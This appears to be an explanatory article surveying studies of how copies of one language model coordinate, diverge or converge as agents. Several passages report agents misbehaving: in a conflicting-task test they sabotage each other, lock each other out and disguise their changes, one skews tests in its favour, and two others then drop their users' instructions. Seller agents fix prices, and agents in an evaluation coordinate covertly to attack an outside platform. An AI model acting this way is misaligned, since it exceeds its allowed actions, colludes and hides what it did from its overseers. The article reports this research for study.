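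Behaving differently was not enough for Llama 8B agents to win. Most of their groups counted as differentiated, but they usually swung between guessing too high and too low until the game ended. Personas helped Gemini and Qwen3 win more often, but adding the instruction to complement the group did not improve on personas alone.

Riedl also found that neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success by itself, but the combination did. In the statistical model, each extra unit of redundancy multiplied synergy's effect on the odds of winning by e^0.24, or about 1.27. This fits the idea that agents need a shared aim as well as different contributions. The added instruction improved success through higher synergy by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, a small gain that narrowly missed statistical significance.

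Qwen3 reasons before answering, and some of its agents got stuck when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because no whole number lies between them. They overlooked that the other agents' guesses had changed too. Riedl added an instruction for Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. The instruction also encouraged agents to keep their guesses unchanged, which can help a group win, so Qwen3's results are not directly comparable with those of the other models.

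Riedl found no sign that particular personas, or more varied sets of personas, affected success or synergy. Personas may therefore work mainly by giving each agent a different text to start from. Giving each agent a different meaningless text, such as a random string, would test this, but the experiment did not include that condition.

Personas have more obvious effects when they describe the behaviour being measured. In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (2026), ten agents posted messages as the audience of an online concert. Without personas, each sent about 32 messages per session, the maximum possible. With personas, their averages ranged from 9.2 to 31.8, and the agents whose prompts described quiet fans sent the fewest. In both studies the designers supplied the differences, so neither shows that agents can develop roles by themselves.

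### Pairs that must split up without talking

Riedl's agents played in groups and did not converse, so the results may not apply to two agents talking. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) used the same game without personas and included pairs. It compared four models with people who had played in groups of the same sizes.

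Agents running on the same model sometimes made identical guesses. In groups of two or three, they still beat people when the feedback was only "too high" or "too low". The models averaged between 6.7 and 9.0 rounds, and people averaged 9.3.

People did better when the feedback included the size of the error, needing 4.3 rounds in these small groups compared with 5.0 to 11.3 for the models. People usually corrected by less than the full error, while the models usually overcorrected. For example, if two agents each guess 10 and learn that the sum is too low by 10, they will overshoot by 10 if each adds 10.

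Some people (4% in small groups and 19% in groups of ten or more) kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players who had to adjust to each other. None of the model agents did this. Mixing different models made the guesses more varied but did not improve the results. When Maini and colleagues told agents in small groups to develop consistent roles, most models needed more rounds. This is another reason to doubt that telling agents to complement each other is enough.

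They then trained a Qwen model to hold its guess more often. Groups did best with versions that held their guess some of the time. A group overshoots the target if all its agents always change their guesses, and never reaches it if none of them ever do.

Giving the copies role names does not solve the problem either. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies collect coloured balls without talking. A ball counted only if exactly one copy picked it, so the copies had to choose different balls in each round. At temperature 0, no pair completed the task, either with identical prompts or with one copy labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". The labels gave the copies different roles but no rule for which ball each should take.

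Asking each copy to predict its partner's choice helped, although only about 30% of these predictions were right. A copy that predicts wrongly may still move to a different ball. A better method had each copy divide the task for the whole team, then take the part that matched its role. Across all the benchmark's tasks, including some where the agents had to choose the same target, success rose from 71.1% with partner prediction to 99.6% with this method. The copies' similarity helped here because both tended to arrive at the same division.

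Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit on what chance can do. If two copies choose from K options with the same odds, the probability that they choose differently is at most

1 − 1/K.

With two options, they will therefore choose the same one at least half the time. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which two copies of a model had to make different choices in a single round. Each copy knew that the other ran on the same model. Some small models scored close to the worst possible result because their copies kept choosing the same option. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best possible result, probably because their copies used some difference between them, perhaps their positions as Player 1 and Player 2.

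### Copies that grow apart without personas

Agents might also develop differences through their own experience. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, placed ten copies of Llama 2 7B on a grid. The copies began with no personality or memories and differed only in their names and positions. At each step, an agent could message nearby agents, and then it updated a written memory and chose where to move.

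Before the first step, a personality test classified nine of the ten agents as one type and the tenth as another. After 100 steps, the agents fell into five types. Their memories had also become distinct, but their messages had not. Agents that met exchanged similar messages and picked up each other's inventions, such as caves and treasure that did not exist on the grid.

The personality result is weak evidence that social contact made the agents into individuals. By the end, each agent had a different memory in its prompt, and any difference in a prompt can change a model's answers. The first test had also placed the agents near the middle of several scales, so a few changed answers could give an agent a new type. Takata and colleagues did not compare these agents with ones that built up memories without meeting other agents.

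The best-controlled study of this question includes that comparison. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, used eight copies of a Qwen3 model with identical system prompts. In the main comparisons, the copies that talked did so in two groups that never met. They spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget, either for community grants or for retraining workers. Before and after, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire that had nothing to do with budgets. The measure of change added up the movement on five traits:

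d = Σ |score after − score before|.

In some runs, none of the copies had private information, so they started out identical. In the grants task, the answers of copies that talked changed by 1.23 points more than the answers of copies that did not. In the retraining task the difference was 0.38 points, which could easily be chance. There were only five runs with conversation and three without, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

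In other runs, where the two groups had private briefs with different priorities, conversation increased the change by about 0.92 points in the grants task and 0.91 in the retraining task. Both increases were significant but modest, at about 0.18 points per trait.

Much of the change did not require a partner. Zheng and colleagues had copies with the same briefs write and reconsider their ideas alone, using the same number of calls to the model. In the grants task, the average change was 0.76 for copies that neither reconsidered alone nor talked, 1.45 for those that worked alone and 1.68 for those that talked. Working alone produced about three quarters of the extra change, and the difference between talking and working alone was not significant. An agent can move away from its starting point just by building up its own history.

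Agents can also move away from their starting point without moving away from each other. In the grants task, conversation raised the average extraversion and neuroticism scores in all eight runs, so the copies partly changed in the same direction. Conversation also made the members of each group more similar while making the two groups more different. When the copies described their views on the budget, their wording became more alike within each group than between the groups, even when no copy had a brief.

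Copies also stay fairly similar when they share one chat. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put agents in group chats to plan projects such as a food delivery app. The prompts gave them names but no roles or personalities. Two AI judges recorded how often each agent did things like taking the lead or agreeing. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical behavior, eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.85, and groups of different models averaged 0.56. The study tested copies of only one model, so copies of other models might be more or less similar.

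Roles that agents take on without assigned personas may not last. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), eight agents that could choose their own roles used 5,006 different role names across many tasks. They divided the labour by specialising again for each task, and did not settle into fixed positions.

Longer-lasting differences may depend on agents spending some time working alone. In *OpenLife* (2026), agents ran for several months, chatting with each other and also working on their own projects. The writing they did alone became easier to tell apart between April and mid-May and stayed distinct through June, but their messages in the shared chat remained almost impossible to tell apart. These agents used different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so they were not all copies of one model. Even so, the result matches the one on the grid, where the agents' private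 memories separated while their messages converged.

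## Copies of one model given the same task or conflicting tasks

Agents that share a workplace read some of the same text, but each also does work that the others never see. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which copies of a Claude model had the same task, and one in which three copies had tasks that could not all succeed. All of the agents were Claude models. Most worked in groups of three or more and interacted through shared files, forums or market listings, so the results may not carry over to two agents in conversation.

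### The same choices from the same start

In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents that all came online at once had to build a game together. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another swarm, each agent had to create something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

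Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance", meaning they often act alike where people would do many different things. Copies of a model that also have the same context and tools can differ only through random sampling. If each copy has a 60% chance of choosing the name "mvp-game-loop", thirty copies choosing independently would pick it 18 times on average, without communicating.

Anthropic did not give these tasks to people, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared human and model answers to the same open-ended prompts. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, answers from one model averaged 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. Answers from one model were therefore 0.200 more similar than answers from different people. Answers from different models, which do not share weights, were 0.093 more similar, so shared weights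 cannot explain almost half of the 0.200 difference.

Copies of a model that act alike waste effort when they cannot divide the work. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. While many separate tests were failing, each copy could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one huge task. According to Anthropic, every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

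Copies of one model can overload a shared resource. Some of the agents in Anthropic's August report had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic does not give the payoffs, but the payoffs in Kundu and colleagues' game can illustrate the problem. Suppose two copies play ten rounds, and each plans to cooperate for eight and then defect for two. If its partner kept cooperating, a copy would earn 8 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 22 points. Because both copies defect in the same rounds, each earns 8 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 18, less than the 20 points for cooperating throughout.

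These agents behaved like a single entity, but they apparently did not plan as one. A copy that expected its partner's choices to match its own would have earned more by cooperating throughout.

Copies with separate interests can also benefit from acting alike. Between three and eight agents competed as sellers, with identical wholesale costs and instructions to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The group set prices much as a single seller would. Human sellers collude too, so shared weights may not be the reason.

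### Whether differences follow the model or the copy

Outside researchers have found that copies of one model often make the same choice where another model makes a different one. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for one investment fund and six questions about the market. A hundred agents ran on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. The researchers kept the agents apart from one another because agents in trial runs had found and copied each other's work.

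When asked whether the market had become more efficient, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured efficiency with autocorrelation, which shows how well one price change predicts the next. Every Opus agent used variance ratios, which compare price swings over longer and shorter periods. Two Sonnet agents picked at random would therefore use the same kind of measure at least 75% of the time, and two Opus agents always would, but a Sonnet agent and an Opus agent would do so at most 13% of the time. The two models' choices differed significantly on all six questions.

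Copies of one model could still reach opposite conclusions. Only copies of Sonnet used autocorrelation. The median estimate was a rise of 1.6% a year among those that ignored whether the autocorrelation was positive or negative, and a fall of 0.6% a year among those that kept the sign. The copies worked separately on the same data and questions, so chance probably led them to different methods.

The pattern also appears in other developers' models. Of 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, 34 measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Gao and Xiao also cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which 158 GPT instances concentrated on a narrow set of methods.

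Copies given the same task may follow similar steps but differ in the details. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated 19 tasks with six models, in 1,140 runs total. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeated runs scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for entering the same information into them.

In *Machine Spirits* (2026), copies of one model traded in a simulated asset market and predicted prices. The study split their average squared error into two parts:

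average of (pᵢ − f)² = (p̄ − f)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

Here pᵢ is one agent's prediction, p̄ is the average prediction and f is the asset's fundamental value. The first part is the error the agents share, and the second comes from differences between them. If f is 100 and two agents predict 108 and 112, the shared part is 100 and the second is 4. With models that produced price bubbles, the agents settled on a common mistaken strategy but still made noticeably different predictions. With models that produced no bubbles, the errors were thousands of times smaller and came mostly from differences between the agents.

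Models with different weights can also behave alike. In El Kandoussi's group chats, the similarity score for groups of different models rose from 0.56 to 0.77 when the prompts used real model names instead of neutral ones, and to 0.89 when the system prompt was empty, slightly above the 0.85 for copies of Llama with names. A model's habits can therefore stay hidden until the context gives the agent a reason to take a particular role in the group.

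Agents can also become more alike by reading each other's work, as happened in a later stage of Gao and Xiao's experiment. Written criticism from other AI agents led 42% of the analysts to change a measure, but the estimates stayed about as spread out as before. Each analyst then saw the five top-rated reports. Among analysts that had used autocorrelation, 71% switched to variance ratios, the measure used in those reports.

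After reading the reports, 87% of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, so the agents seemed to be swapping measures more than agreeing on one. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these changes and think the agents were imitating the reports.

Agents can therefore make the same mistake because one copied it from another or because they faced the same situation. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes both routes and warns that bad behaviour in one instance may quickly appear in many others. Anderson recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally one from a different family. The same argument applies when one copy writes and another checks, because the checker may share the habit that caused the mistake.

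### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based its test of conflicting tasks on something it had seen in real use. Three instances of one model each had to port the same Python program to a different language. The program was on a machine that all three could change, and none started with any information about the others. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran the test 120 times per model.

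With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others' work, for example by locking each other out or disguising who had made a change.

Anthropic sorted the runs by whether one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was never settled. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

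The 98% figure refers to how the conflicts ended, and some of those runs were not peaceful before that. Agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out first, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster and are not necessarily better at coordinating.

Agents that made peace removed their harmful code and often left notes in text files or commit messages, where they apologised, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. A copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program). It praised the others and blamed itself, so it still regarded itself and its peers as separate agents, each responsible for its own actions.

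In several runs, Mythos 5 agents compared how well the program performed in each language and agreed to use the one that performed best. In one run, the agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents stopped following their users' instructions. They did so under an agreement, so this was not echoing.

These agents did not treat each other as one party despite their shared weights, but they may not have known that the others were copies. One Mythos Preview agent worried about harming "real colleagues" while considering whether to lock the others out. In Kundu and colleagues' games, most models cooperated more when the prompt said that their partner made decisions the same way they did. Anthropic could test whether this also holds for these agents by telling some groups at the start that all three agents run on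 the same model.

The agents also held on to their assignments much more firmly than the customers in the Salesforce negotiations did. It may have helped that moving code to another language, unlike playing a customer, is ordinary work for a coding assistant, and that each agent could check whether its own version was running.

Copies with separate goals, working for different languages, still became suspicious in the same way and used the same kinds of sabotage. Outcomes varied more clearly with the model. Mythos 5 groups nearly always made peace, while Opus 4.6 groups usually did not. However, Anthropic does not measure how similar the three agents in a group were, and in some runs one kept fighting after the others had given up.

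Agents sometimes go along with their peers. Anderson describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The agents found each other through a hidden message board and began to call themselves a "swarm". One justified continuing the attack by noting that its peers were doing it. The agents were all seeking the answers to their evaluation, so they had less reason to fight. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others.

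### Specialisation within a swarm

Copies with the same prompt can also take on different work. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They built their own tools and came to specialise in particular ways of finding flaws.

Anthropic did not give these agents personas or assign them areas, so their differences probably came from their histories. An agent that builds a tool for one kind of flaw has a reason to keep looking for that kind, and its forum posts give the others a reason to look elsewhere. In the branch-name example, the agents had just started and had almost no history to make them differ. *OpenLife* made the effect of history more direct by having each agent write files about who it was and how it should act, which the program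 loaded whenever the agent woke up.

Anthropic reports that the agents specialised, but it did not measure how different they became or how long each one kept its speciality. The number of flaws found can't replace those measurements. The Mythos Preview swarm found 266 flaws, while separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21. But the swarm used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

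When agents had to build on each other's work, some avoided conflict by working separately. In later versions of the game-building experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and most never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly wrote their own files and left the others' alone. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted. Prompts that listed the teams to form, or made one agent chief executive, made little difference.

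The agents could be told apart by which files each one owned, but they may have behaved identically within those files, using the same style and methods.

Copies that know different things can also still make the same choice. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four copies had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each copy also knew facts the others didn't, and together these pointed to the better one. After a discussion, the majority of a Mythos 5 group voted for the better option in about 85% of cases. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In most of these groups, the copies either kept decisive information to themselves or failed to persuade the others with it.
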